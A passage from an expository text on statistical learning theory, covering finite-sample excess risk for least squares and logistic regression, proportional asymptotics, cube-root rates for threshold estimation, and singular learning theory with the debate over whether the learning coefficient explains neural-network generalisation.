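The figures are multiples of σ². The limit is off by 1% at d = 10 and n = 1,000, by a factor of two at d = 100 and n = 200, and by a factor of twelve when n is only slightly larger than d.

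Normal inputs are close to the best case. Mourtada proves that, whatever the input distribution, no estimator can keep its average excess risk below σ²d/(n − d + 1) for every β. The proof uses leverage, the weight that an example's own outcome has in its fitted value. The average excess risk of least squares equals σ² times the average of L/(1 − L), where L is the leverage of a new example added to the sample. The leverages of the n + 1 examples sum to d, so L averages d/(n + 1). Since L/(1 − L) is convex, its average is at least its value at d/(n + 1), which is d/(n − d + 1).

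Excess risk can be much larger with other inputs. Suppose one input is a yes/no variable that is "yes" for 1% of cases. A sample of 1,000 contains no "yes" with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 4 in 100,000, and such a sample gives no information about that variable's coefficient. The coefficient could be arbitrarily large, so the worst-case average excess risk is infinite. Percentiles of the excess risk avoid this problem, as in the help desk example.

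### When the curvature depends on the parameter

Squared error is easy to analyse because its curvature is the same at every parameter value, so the sample only needs to be large enough to estimate one matrix, the average of XXᵀ. For light-tailed inputs, Ostrovskii and Bach put the necessary sample size at order d + log(1/δ). The sample's curvature is then within a factor of two of the true curvature in every direction.

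The Taylor expansion behind the normal limit uses the curvature at θ*, the parameter with the smallest risk, so it is accurate only near θ*. In logistic regression, the curvature changes with the parameter because an example to which the model assigns probability q contributes q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 50% and about 0.01 at q = 99%. A finite-sample proof therefore has to show that the estimate probably lands in some region around θ*, a step called localisation, and that the curvature is nearly constant across that region.

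Spokoiny (2012), in *Parametric estimation. Finite sample theory*, does this for a wide range of models, including wrong ones. The region is an ellipsoid around θ*. If its squared radius is of order d + t, in units of the estimate's standard error, the estimate falls outside with probability at most e^(−t). Inside, Spokoiny bounds the log-likelihood between two quadratic functions, one slightly flatter than the Taylor approximation and one slightly steeper. The maximum of the log-likelihood therefore lies between the maxima of the two quadratics, which have explicit formulas. For independent data the flattening and steepening are of relative size √(d/n), so n has to be large compared with d. Ignoring constants, the relative size is 0.1 for d = 10 and n = 1,000 but 0.7 for d = 100 and n = 200, where the two quadratics are too far apart to be useful. Letting n grow with d fixed recovers the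 classical theorems.

This argument needs light-tailed gradients at every parameter value. Ostrovskii and Bach avoid this by using self-concordance, a bound on a loss function's third derivative in terms of its second. In logistic regression, the second derivative with respect to the log-odds is q(1 − q) and the third is q(1 − q)(1 − 2q), which is never larger in absolute value. Moving an example's log-odds by 1 therefore changes its curvature by at most a factor of e. So the quadratic approximation is good as long as the log-odds of typical examples differ by less than about 1 between θ* and the estimate.

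In units that account for the curvature H, the estimate typically lies about √(d_eff/n) from θ*, where d_eff is the effective dimension. In the matching units, a typical input has length at most √(ρd), where ρ is the smallest number for which E[XXᵀ] is at most ρH in every direction. This constant is large when the risk is much flatter than the spread of the inputs would suggest. The log-odds at a typical input therefore differ from their values at θ* by at most about the product of these lengths, √(ρ·d_eff·d/n). Keeping this below 1 requires n of order ρ·d_eff·d, the critical sample size. Above that size, the excess risk is within a constant factor of its asymptotic value with high probability.

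Ostrovskii and Bach remove ρ for losses that satisfy a stricter form of self-concordance, in which the third derivative is at most twice the 3/2 power of the second. The critical size is then of order d_eff·d. They also construct a substitute for the logistic loss that has this property. If the inputs, weighted by the square root of the curvature, have light tails throughout a neighbourhood of θ* and not just at θ*, the critical size falls to order max(d_eff, d log d) for the stricter losses and max(ρ·d_eff, d log d) for logistic regression. Ostrovskii and Bach conjecture that these sizes are the best possible up to the log d factor. With d = d_eff = 100, the light-tail condition reduces the critical size for the stricter losses from 10,000 to about 460, ignoring constants that neither result specifies.

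In logistic regression, ρ is 4 when all the true coefficients are zero, because every example then has curvature 0.25. With normal inputs, ρ grows no faster than the cube of the signal strength, which is the standard deviation of the true log-odds. Without restrictions on the inputs, ρ can be much larger. If every example has log-odds of 10 or −10, the curvature is about 0.000045 and ρ is about 22,000.

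### Logistic regression: when the estimate exists

With a finite sample, the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of a logistic regression may not exist. If some linear rule labels every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the log loss, so the loss has no minimum. This problem does not appear in the limit theorem because, with d and θ* fixed, the probability of such a linearly separable sample goes to zero as the sample grows.

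Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, found how large a sample must be for the MLE to exist with high probability when the model is correct and the inputs are independent standard normals. Let B be the signal strength, or e if that is larger. There are universal constants c₁ and c₂ such that, if n ≥ c₁B(d + t), then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) the MLE exists and its excess log loss is at most c₂(d + t)/n. The condition on n is necessary up to the constant, because if n is below a smaller multiple of B(d + t), with d at least 70 and t at least 1, the MLE fails to exist with probability at least e^(−t). So once the sample is large enough for the MLE to usually exist, its excess log loss is already of the order the limit suggests.

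Previous results were much weaker. Chardon and colleagues calculate that the analysis by Ostrovskii and Bach, once it includes the constants that depend on the distribution, needs n of order B⁸d and gives an excess risk of order B³d/n. At B = 5, the factor B⁸ is about 390,000, whereas the corresponding factor in the new theorem is 5.

A stronger signal makes the direction of θ* easier to estimate but its length harder to estimate. The error in the direction is of order √(d/(Bn)), and the error in the length is of order √(B³d/n). With B = 10, d = 50 and n = 5,000, and ignoring constants, the direction is off by 0.03 radians and the length by 3.2, about a third of its true value. A model with errors of this size ranks cases well but gives unreliable probabilities. If the model is wrong, the t terms in both the sample size and the excess risk grow by a factor of B. Chardon and colleagues show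 that this factor cannot be improved, apart from logarithms in B.

The theorem extends to other light-tailed inputs if they also put enough probability near the boundary where the log-odds are zero, because examples far from it carry almost no information about θ*. For example, suppose the input coordinates are independent and equal to +1 or −1, and the true model gives the first coordinate a weight of 10 and ignores the rest. Every example then has log-odds of ±10, and its label disagrees with the first coordinate with probability 0.000045. A sample of 1,000 contains no disagreements 96% of the time, in which case it is separable and no estimate exists. The necessary sample size in this example is exponential in B. For other directions of θ*, the same inputs behave like normal ones up to signal strengths of order √d.

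### Five observations for every variable

Textbooks often advise having at least five or ten observations for each variable. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, tested this advice by simulating 4,000 observations of 800 independent normal inputs, or five per input. The logistic model was correct and the signal strength was √5 ≈ 2.24. About 95% of the true probabilities then lie between 1.1% and 98.9%, which makes the problem moderately difficult.

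The estimates were systematically too large, scattering around a line of slope 1.499 instead of 1 when plotted against the true coefficients. If all log-odds are inflated by this factor, the model turns a true probability of 73% into 82%, and one of 95% into 99%. The estimated coefficients of irrelevant variables had a standard deviation of 4.75 across 10,000 simulated data sets, while the Fisher information predicts 2.66. An interval of ±1.96 × 2.66 around such an estimate contains the true value of zero only 73% of the time. The standard errors from the software R were larger than 2.66, but for the coefficient that Sur and Candès tracked they never reached 4.5.

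Sur and Candès also computed p-values for an irrelevant variable with the likelihood ratio test, which relies on Wilks' theorem. With a valid test, 5% of these p-values would be below 5%, but 10.8% were. The error was worse at the strict thresholds analysts use when they test many variables at once. 0.136% of the p-values were below 0.01%, about 14 times the expected share.

These failures are compatible with the theorem of Chardon and colleagues. The excess risk can be of order d/n, up to an unspecified constant, even when the estimates are substantially biased and their standard errors are too small by nearly half.

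### A limit in which the number of variables grows too

Sur and Candès explain their simulation with a different limit, often called proportional asymptotics, in which the sample size n and the number of variables d both go to infinity while d/n and the signal strength stay fixed. Unlike in the classical limit, the noise from the large number of variables does not disappear.

In this limit, the estimate of a coefficient βⱼ behaves on average like α*βⱼ + σ*Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. The values of α* and σ* solve a system of three equations that depends only on d/n and the signal strength. For the simulated problem, α* = 1.499 and σ* = 4.744, matching the observed slope and standard deviation. For an irrelevant variable, twice the log-likelihood ratio converges to a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, multiplied by a factor above 1 that the same equations determine.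 As d/n goes to zero, α* and this factor go to 1 and the classical theory applies again.

The corrected formulas were accurate at realistic sizes. With d/n = 0.1, the limiting α* is 1.1678, and simulations with 2,000 observations gave 1.1703. With 8,000 observations and 800 variables, 5.01% of the corrected p-values were below 0.05 and 0.008% were below 0.0001.

The equations have a solution only where the MLE exists in the limit. If the labels are unrelated to the inputs, this requires n > 2d, and a stronger signal requires a larger n. Sur and Candès use this boundary to estimate the unknown signal strength. They draw smaller and smaller subsamples until the data become linearly separable, then infer the signal strength from the ratio of d to the subsample size at that point.

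Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, extended the theory to correlated normal inputs and to variables that do matter, as long as no single coefficient is too large. Their interval for a coefficient is

(β̂ⱼ ± 1.96 σ*/(√n τⱼ)) / α*

where τⱼ is the standard deviation of variable j given all the others. Dividing by α* removes the bias. In the limit, the intervals for all the variables in a single data set cover 95% of the true coefficients.

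Linear regression has a simpler version of the same correction. If d/n converges to κ, the average excess risk with normal inputs converges to σ²κ/(1 − κ). At d = 100 and n = 200, this formula gives σ², while the exact value is 1.01σ² and the classical limit gives 0.5σ². It is also closer to the exact value than the classical limit at d = 10 and n = 1,000, so an analyst can use it without first deciding whether d is "large".

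The classical limit holds for almost any input distribution, whereas the proportional theory behind the correction assumes normal inputs and a correct logistic model. In simulations with genetic data, where each input is 0, 1 or 2, the corrected formulas still worked, and Sur and Candès expect them to hold for light-tailed inputs in general. The formulas would fail for the ±1 inputs above, where one coefficient dominates. The proportional theory is also a limit theorem, so it doesn't state how large a sample is needed.

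### A confidence set that holds at every sample size

If the logistic model is correct, it is possible to have a finite-sample guarantee with no condition on the inputs at all. Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*, study the statistic Λ(θ), the largest log-likelihood that any parameter can achieve on the sample minus the log-likelihood at θ. It is well defined even when the sample is separable and the MLE does not exist. They prove that for every fixed set of inputs, every true θ* and every n ≥ d,

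Pr( Λ(θ*) ≤ d log(en/d) + log(1/δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The set of all θ that satisfy the inequality is therefore a confidence set with coverage at least 1 − δ at every n.

By Markov's inequality, the probability that Λ(θ*) exceeds s is at most e^(−s) times the average of exp(Λ(θ*)). The probability of each labelling under θ* cancels in that average, leaving a sum over all possible labellings of the n inputs, where each term is the highest probability that any θ gives the labelling. A labelling that some linear rule produces contributes 1, because large weights bring its probability arbitrarily close to 1. The sum is therefore at least the number of such labellings, and it is at most (en/d)^d, the same expression as in the Sauer–Shelah lemma. The counting argument from PAC theory thus gives a confidence set for a parametric model.

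With d = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 59, against 9.2 from Wilks' theorem. Where the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic, the guaranteed set is about 2.5 times as wide as the Wilks set in every direction. With three or more inputs, the log(en/d) factor is unavoidable in the worst case, because for some inputs and parameters the 1 − δ quantile of Λ(θ*) is of this order. With one input the factor disappears, and with two it shrinks to log log log n. For independent normal inputs, the quantile is of order d + log(1/δ), as in the classical limit, for any true θ*, even one that changes with n.

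It takes less data to reach the classical order of magnitude than the classical distribution. For normal inputs and θ* = 0, the 2026 paper shows that the chi-square approximation to 2Λ is accurate when d^(3/2)/n is small and fails otherwise. The exponent makes sense if the mean of 2Λ has a relative error of order d/n, which is a shift of about d²/n. The chi-square distribution has standard deviation √(2d), so the shift is negligible only if d²/n is small compared with √d, that is, if d^(3/2)/n is small. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, d^(3/2)/n is 0.03. For Sur and Candès's 800 variables and 4,000 observations, it is 5.7.

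### Why some bounds shrink like d/n and others like √(d/n)

Above its critical sample size, a parametric model has excess risk of order d/n, while the agnostic PAC rate is √(d/n). The rates differ partly because the first is for log loss and the second is for error rate. When the logistic model is wrong, the parameter with the smallest log loss may not give the linear classifier with the fewest errors, so a small excess log loss does not guarantee an error rate close to the lowest in the class.

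The loss also determines how much data the learner needs to distinguish good predictors from slightly worse ones. ERM chooses a predictor f over the best one, f*, only if sampling noise reverses the order of their average losses. If V is the variance of the difference between their losses on one example, the difference between their average losses on n examples has standard deviation √(V/n). ERM is therefore unlikely to choose an f whose excess risk r is much larger than √(V/n).

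If V is at most a constant C times r (the Bernstein condition), then r is at most about √(Cr/n), which means r is at most about C/n. If V instead stays near 1 however small r is, the argument only gives a bound of about 1/√n. Choosing among many predictors makes the bound depend on d as well.

The Bernstein condition holds for smooth losses when the risk is curved near its minimum. If two parameters differ by a small amount Δ, their losses on each example differ by an amount of order Δ, so the variance V of that difference is of order Δ². Near the minimum of a curved risk, the excess risk r is also of order Δ². The error rate has no such curvature, but the condition still holds for it in the realizable case, where f* makes no errors. The difference in losses is then the loss of f, which is 0 or 1 and has variance at most r. This is why realizable PAC bounds shrink like d/n.

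The earlier example of choosing between "always 1" and "always 0", for a label that is 1 with probability 50.5%, shows the contrast. The two classifiers disagree on every input, so V is close to 1 although their risks differ by only 0.01. The table uses the normal approximation to compare ERM's average excess error rate with the average excess log loss of the maximum likelihood estimate of the probability that the label is 1.

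| n | Log loss, 50.5% | Error rate, 50.5% | Error rate, hardest probability for this n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0038 | 0.0054 (at 51.2%) |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 (at 50.4%) |
| 100,000 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 | 0.00054 (at 50.1%) |

With the probability fixed at 50.5%, the excess error rate eventually falls exponentially with n, because the more common label in a large sample is almost always the more probable one. The 1/√n rate appears only when the probability moves closer to 50% as n grows. An agnostic PAC bound must hold for all these distributions at once, so it cannot shrink faster than 1/√n.

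Worst-case distributions also slow the convergence of excess log loss. For logistic regression, a standard uniform convergence argument bounds the excess log loss by order B√(d/n), without using curvature, when the learner considers only parameters of length up to about B. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound of the same form, up to logarithms, for gradient descent with early stopping. Such bounds apply below the critical sample size but are weak above it. With B = 5, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the formula gives 0.16 before constants, while the d/(2n) law gives 0.0005.

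Chardon and colleagues (2024) cite a 2014 lower bound for inputs of length at most R and parameters of length at most B. For any learner that returns a single logistic model, some distribution keeps the average excess log loss at order 1/√n until n is exponential in BR. The log-odds can be as large as BR, where the curvature is about e^(−BR), so the risk is hard to distinguish from a linear function until the sample is large. If the constant in the exponent were 1, the slow rate would last until about 22,000 examples for BR = 10 and about 485 million for BR = 20. A learner can avoid this by averaging the predictions of many logistic models, which gives a rule outside the class. Ostrovskii and Bach describe such a learner from 2018, whose excess risk is of order d/n, up to factors logarithmic in BR, n and 1/δ, even for these distributions.

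## Parametric models whose estimates are not normal in the limit

A fixed number of parameters does not guarantee a normal limit, because the Taylor argument also needs a loss that changes smoothly with the parameter and a risk that curves upwards in every direction from its minimum. A loss that counts classification errors is not smooth, and the risk of a neural network does not curve upwards in every direction. Limit theorems exist for both cases, but the limits are not normal.

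### Choosing a threshold by counting errors

Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the label be 1 with probability x when X = x, and 0 otherwise. The best rule predicts 1 when x is at least 1/2, and it errs 25% of the time. A learner that is not given this rule chooses the threshold a with the fewest errors on the sample. Its excess risk is (a − 1/2)².

The risk is a smooth parabola, but the empirical risk is a step function of a that jumps by 1/n at each example. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so setting the derivative to zero does not help the learner find the minimum.

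Moving the threshold from 1/2 to 1/2 + u changes the prediction only for the roughly nu examples in between. Each one labelled 1 adds an error and each one labelled 0 removes one. Labels of 1 are slightly more common there, so the number of errors rises by nu² on average, with a standard deviation of about √(nu). With n = 1,000 and u = 0.1, about 100 examples lie in between, and the move adds 10 errors on average with a standard deviation of 10, so the error counts often don't show that 0.6 is worse than the best threshold, 1/2. The average rise and the noise are equal when nu² = √(nu), which gives u = n^(−1/3).

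Mohammadi and van de Geer (2005), in *Asymptotics in Empirical Risk Minimization*, explain the rate with the same balance between curvature and noise. The limit theorem behind it comes from Kim and Pollard (1990), in *Cube Root Asymptotics*. Write the threshold as 1/2 + t/n^(1/3) and divide the change in the number of errors by n^(1/3). As n grows, the result converges to W(t) + t², where W is two-sided Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk that starts at 0 and runs in both directions. The best threshold on the sample therefore satisfies

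n^(1/3) (â − 1/2) → Z, the value of t at which W(t) + t² is smallest

The distribution of Z is named after Herman Chernoff, who found it in 1964 while studying how to estimate a distribution's peak by the centre of the fixed-length interval that contains the most observations. Balabdaoui and Wellner (2012), in *Chernoff's density is log-concave*, show that it also appears in non-parametric problems, such as estimating a regression function known only to be increasing. The distribution is symmetric, has variance 0.264 and puts 95% of its probability between −0.998 and 0.998. At n = 1,000 the chosen threshold therefore lies between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 95% of samples. Halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a 1/√n rate.

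The excess risk is the squared error of the threshold, so it shrinks like n^(−2/3) and averages about 0.264/n^(2/3). This fits the earlier argument about the variance V of the difference between two predictors' losses. When the threshold is off by u, V is about u and the excess risk r is u², so V is about √r. V shrinks with r, but more slowly than the Bernstein condition requires, and the rate falls between 1/n and 1/√n.

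Kim and Pollard's theorem also covers linear classifiers with several inputs. *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction* (2026) applies it to them, assuming that the best classifier is unique, the inputs have a smooth distribution and the risk has positive curvature at its minimum. Confidence intervals are harder to get than for maximum likelihood because the empirical risk has no curvature to estimate and the ordinary bootstrap gives the wrong distribution even in the limit. The scale of the limit depends on how steeply the label probability crosses one half, which the analyst has to estimate separately.

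### Logistic regression on the same data

Logistic regression can also give a threshold, the point where its fitted probability equals 1/2. The logistic model is wrong here because the true probability is a straight line, but the problem is symmetric around 1/2, so the best logistic curve crosses 1/2 in the right place. By the sandwich formula, √n times the threshold's error converges to a normal distribution with variance 0.226, so the average excess error rate is about 0.226/n.

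| n | Fewest errors on the sample | Logistic regression | Lowest worst-case average for any learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0026 | 0.00023 | 0.0054 |
| 10,000 | 0.00057 | 0.000023 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000026 | 0.00000023 | 0.00017 |

The first two columns of error rates use the limiting formulas. The last column is Kontorovich and Pinelis's 0.17√(d/n) with d = 1, the VC dimension of thresholds. Logistic regression does much better than error counting because it uses all the examples. The error count near the best threshold depends on only about n^(2/3) of them, or about 100 when n = 1,000.

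This advantage depends on the symmetry. Suppose the label is 1 with probability x², which crosses one half at x = 0.707. The best logistic curve crosses one half at about 0.682, so the excess error rate of logistic regression never falls much below 0.0009. The average excess error rate of error counting is about 0.235/n^(2/3) here, so error counting has the lower error rate once n is somewhere above 4,000 examples.

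Merkl and Mohammadi (2007), in *Optimal third root asymptotic bounds in the statistical estimation of thresholds*, proved that no estimator converges faster than n^(−1/3) uniformly over even a small neighbourhood of distributions with smooth densities. They also proved a pointwise version. For any faster rate and any estimator, every such neighbourhood contains a single distribution on which the error exceeds that rate, with probability close to 1/4 or more, at arbitrarily large sample sizes. Logistic regression can therefore achieve its 1/√n rate on the symmetric distribution only by doing worse on nearby distributions. Merkl and Mohammadi still reduce the constant by fitting straight lines to the label densities around the error-counting threshold and using them to refine it. When the densities are smooth, this can make n^(1/3) times the error as small as desired in the limit.

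The worst-case rate of 1/√n comes from distributions where the label probability crosses one half with a small slope. If the slope at the crossing is s instead of 1, the threshold's error grows by a factor of s^(−2/3), and the average excess risk becomes 0.264 s^(−1/3)/n^(2/3). If the slope shrinks with the sample size as s = 1/√n, this formula gives an excess risk of order 1/√n, and the threshold's error is as wide as the whole interval. For any fixed slope, however, the n^(−2/3) rate eventually holds.

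Mohammadi and van de Geer also give rates for other ways that p(x), the probability of label 1, can cross 1/2. They use a margin condition introduced by Alexandre Tsybakov, which requires |2p(x) − 1| to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the best threshold raised to a power k. If the inputs are spread evenly around the threshold, the excess risk is at most of order n^(−(1+k)/(1+2k)).

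| How the label probability crosses one half | k | Excess risk | Its value at n = 1,000, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| It jumps, for instance from 10% to 90% | 0 | 1/n | 0.001 |
| Along a straight line | 1 | n^(−2/3) | 0.010 |
| Along a cubic curve, flat at the crossing | 3 | n^(−4/7) | 0.019 |
| Ever flatter | grows without limit | approaches 1/√n | 0.032 |

Learning slows down when many examples near the threshold have labels that are close to a coin flip. Noisy labels alone do not slow it down, since the noiseless threshold has the same 1/n rate as the first row.

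### When different parameters give the same predictor

The second failure occurs even with a smooth loss. An example is the model y = abx + noise, where a and b are parameters, the noise is standard normal and x² averages 1. If the true slope is zero, the excess log loss of (a, b) is (ab)²/2, which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0. The best parameters therefore form two crossing lines instead of a single point.

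In a linear regression whose slope is written as the product ab, the Fisher information matrix for (a, b) has a² and b² on its diagonal and ab in the other two entries. Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0 at every parameter value, so it has no inverse, and the normal limit requires one. At a = b = 0 the whole matrix is zero. The sample determines the product ab, whose MLE is the least-squares slope and has an ordinary normal limit. But the separate estimates of a and b have no limiting distribution, because every pair with the right product fits equally well.

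If the true slope were not zero, we could replace ab with a single parameter c and recover the classical theory. At zero, this replacement hides the fact that many more pairs (a, b) have a product near 0 than near any other value. This matters to a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior distribution over the parameters, reweights it by how well each parameter value fits the data, and predicts with the weighted average. The learner therefore favours small slopes even if its prior treats a and b evenly.

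Models with this kind of redundancy are called singular. One example is a mixture that draws from a normal distribution with mean μ with probability q, and otherwise from a standard normal. If the data are all standard normal, the model is correct whenever q = 0 or μ = 0, and for small q and μ the excess log loss is about (qμ)²/2. Similarly, if a hidden unit in a neural network computes b·tanh(ax) and is not needed to fit the data, either weight can be zero. Networks also have redundancies at every parameter value. With the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the predictions unchanged.

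### The learning coefficient

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for these models. It replaces the parameter count with a number λ, the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of good parameters shrinks as the standard for "good" rises. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters whose excess log loss is below ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

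where C is a constant and the whole number m is the multiplicity of λ.

In a regular model with d parameters, the excess loss is a sum of d squares near its minimum. The good parameters fill a ball of radius proportional to √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. For the product model, let a and b be uniform between −1 and 1 and write t = √(2ε). The good pairs satisfy |ab| < t, and their probability is t(1 + log(1/t)). So λ = 1/2 and m = 2, although d/2 = 1 for this two-parameter model. When t falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the probability falls from 0.056 to 0.0079, a factor of about seven. In a regular model with two parameters, it would fall by a factor of 100.

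The learning coefficient appears in an expansion of the free energy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bayesian learner gave to the whole sample in advance. Parameters with excess loss much above 1/n contribute little to that probability, because n examples are enough to rule them out. The probability is therefore about V(1/n) times the probability that the best parameter θ* gives the sample. Taking logarithms gives

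free energy = n Rₙ(θ*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded in probability

For a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, which is the BIC penalty on this scale. For the product model at n = 1,000, the BIC penalty for two parameters is 6.91, while the true penalty, excluding the bounded term, is 3.45 − 1.93 = 1.52.

The Bayesian learner's log loss on the next example is the increase in free energy when that example arrives. On average, this exceeds the best possible loss by about λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is close to λ/n. This is Watanabe's law for the average excess risk, and for a regular model it gives d/(2n). For the product model at n = 1,000 it gives 0.0005. The log log term reduces this by 1/(n log n), to about 0.00036, so the leading term alone can be quite inaccurate at ordinary sample sizes.

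A model may contain several kinds of solution, each with its own loss and its own λ. The posterior, which is the learner's reweighted distribution over parameters, concentrates on the kind with the lowest free energy. Suppose a complex solution has a log loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 5. Ignoring smaller terms, the posterior favours the complex solution once 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, at about 4,200 examples. *Patterning* (2026) relies on the same principle, which Watanabe called internal model selection, to explain why the posterior favours the solution with the lower λ when losses are equal. In Filan's 2024 interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, warned that unknown terms in the free energy could hide such transitions in real systems. In his group's small experiments, the bounded term was large enough to matter.

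### Measuring λ in trained networks

λ is known exactly for only a few kinds of model. One is the linear network with a single hidden layer, which multiplies its input by two matrices. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found a formula for its λ in 2005. A network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs has 200 weights, so d/2 is 100. Its λ falls from 50 when the true matrix has full rank to 47 when it has rank 5 and 37.5 when it is zero.

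*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) computes λ exactly for singular models with two parameters, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) bounds λ from above for networks with smooth activation functions. In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) studies networks with polynomial activations at certain points where the set of functions they can represent is singular. He proves that λ at these points is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the network's symmetries, with multiplicity one, although one would expect it to be lower.

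For large networks, researchers estimate a local version of λ by sampling. As *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains, the local coefficient measures volume only in a small ball around one minimum θ*. The estimator starts from a trained network and samples nearby weights using gradient steps with added random noise. It then multiplies the average rise in training loss by n/log n. In a regular model the rise averages (d/2)(log n)/n, so the estimate is d/2, the correct value. With n = 1,000,000, an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 724, regardless of the number of weights.

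*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applied this estimator to the Pythia family of language models and compressed the same models by several methods, including storing weights with fewer bits and replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones. The estimates tracked how far the models could be compressed, in some cases linearly. This makes sense if λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set. Murfet told Filan that in an earlier study of language models with about three million parameters, training went through four or five stages that were mostly invisible in the loss curve.

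These results support the estimator as a measure of complexity, but they do not show that its value equals λ. *Exact Algebraic Computation* notes that nobody has proved the sampling converges. Where λ is unknown, it is also hard to check whether the sampler has run long enough.

### The dispute over generalisation

Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. Skalse compares a network with 500,000 parameters, which generalises well after training on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, with a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points, which probably would not. A low λ means that many nearby parameters give almost the same function, but that function need not be simple. Which functions have a low λ depends on how the model maps parameters to functions, and the general theorems hold whether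 that map is good or bad for generalisation.

Skalse's own example is a fourth-degree polynomial with 15 parameters. Its constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The constant 1 and x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1), and he argued that x⁴ has the lower λ, which appears to be a mistake. When the inputs vary enough to distinguish polynomials, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the log log term favours the constant.

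A simpler model shows that his general point still holds. Let f(x) = (1 − a²)x⁴ + a², with one parameter a. At a = 0 the function is x⁴, and the excess loss nearby is proportional to a⁴, so λ = 1/4. At a = 1 the function is the constant 1, and the excess loss nearby is approximately proportional to (a − 1)², so λ = 1/2. This learner has more prior probability close to x⁴ than close to the constant, and it satisfies the assumptions of the theory.

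Skalse also argued that a theorem about infinite data adds little, because PAC theory already shows that ERM over a class of finite VC dimension approaches the best risk in the class. He called Watanabe's result a "Bayesian sleight of hand" that guarantees good performance only relative to the learner's own prior. This is not quite right, because the λ/n law holds for each fixed true distribution that the model can represent, and does not average over the prior. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* compares λ with the VC dimension, but points out that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the parameter map together, and describes the average case. The PAC theorem gives the same worst-case rate for every distribution, and for large networks its bound is vacuous at realistic sample sizes. Neither theorem explains why a network with ten parameters for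 every image does well.

Murfet accepted much of the criticism in his replies to the post. He separated the question of how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks do so on natural data. He thought the theory nearly answered the first, with remaining gaps such as the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. He said the theory reduces the second to why networks have low learning coefficients on natural data, and that he did not know much about the answer. Skalse agreed that this reduction was not trivial. Murfet also conceded that some popular accounts had misled readers, though the published summary of a later talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, still presents the theory as explaining why networks generalise.

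Another reply in the same discussion gives a reason to expect low coefficients. If a network of width three generated the data and the learner uses width four, the spare unit lets the weights move in extra directions without changing the function. λ is therefore lower when the data come from a smaller network. In the linear network, for example, λ falls from 50 to 37.5 as the truth becomes simpler. Skalse replied, fairly, that this assumes the learner's bias matches the world. That assumption is about the data, so no theorem about the model can establish it.

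Dmitry Vaintrob raised a different objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts the limit but doubts that real networks are near it, because in the worst case the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The theory also needs exact redundancy. If the true matrix in the linear network has ten singular values (its strengths along ten separate directions) of 0.01 instead of zero, its λ is 50. But until n is well above 10,000, the data can hardly distinguish it from the zero matrix, whose λ is 37.5. One of these two values is still roughly right at most sample sizes. Vaintrob notes, however, that the singular values of real weight matrices fall off gradually, roughly as a power law, with no gap between large and negligible ones. He reports that the singular prediction then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

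Vaintrob nevertheless values the measurements. In his work with Nina Panickssery on networks that learn modular addition, the estimated coefficient tracked the difference between networks that had learned a general method and those that had memorised the answers. He attributes such results to general links between statistical physics and Bayesian learning, which do not require a singular limit. Murfet holds that only experiments can settle whether an asymptotic formula works at a given sample size. He reports that the free energy formula did surprisingly well at small n in toy models, and considers its accuracy for large language models an open question.

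## Non-parametric learners: nearest neighbours, trees and kernels

The nearest-neighbour rule has no fixed list of parameters, because its prediction depends on every example it has stored, so there is no parameter estimate whose error could have a limiting distribution. VC bounds give no guarantee either, because the classifiers that the 1-nearest-neighbour rule can return have infinite VC dimension: the rule reproduces the labels of any training set of distinct points, however they are labelled. Decision trees that can grow without limit also have infinite VC dimension.

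Statisticians therefore study the risk of these learners directly. Here R* is the smallest risk that any rule could have, without restriction to a class.

### One neighbour in the limit

Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1. The best rule picks the more probable label, so it errs at x with probability r(x) = min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), and its overall error rate R* is the average of r(X).

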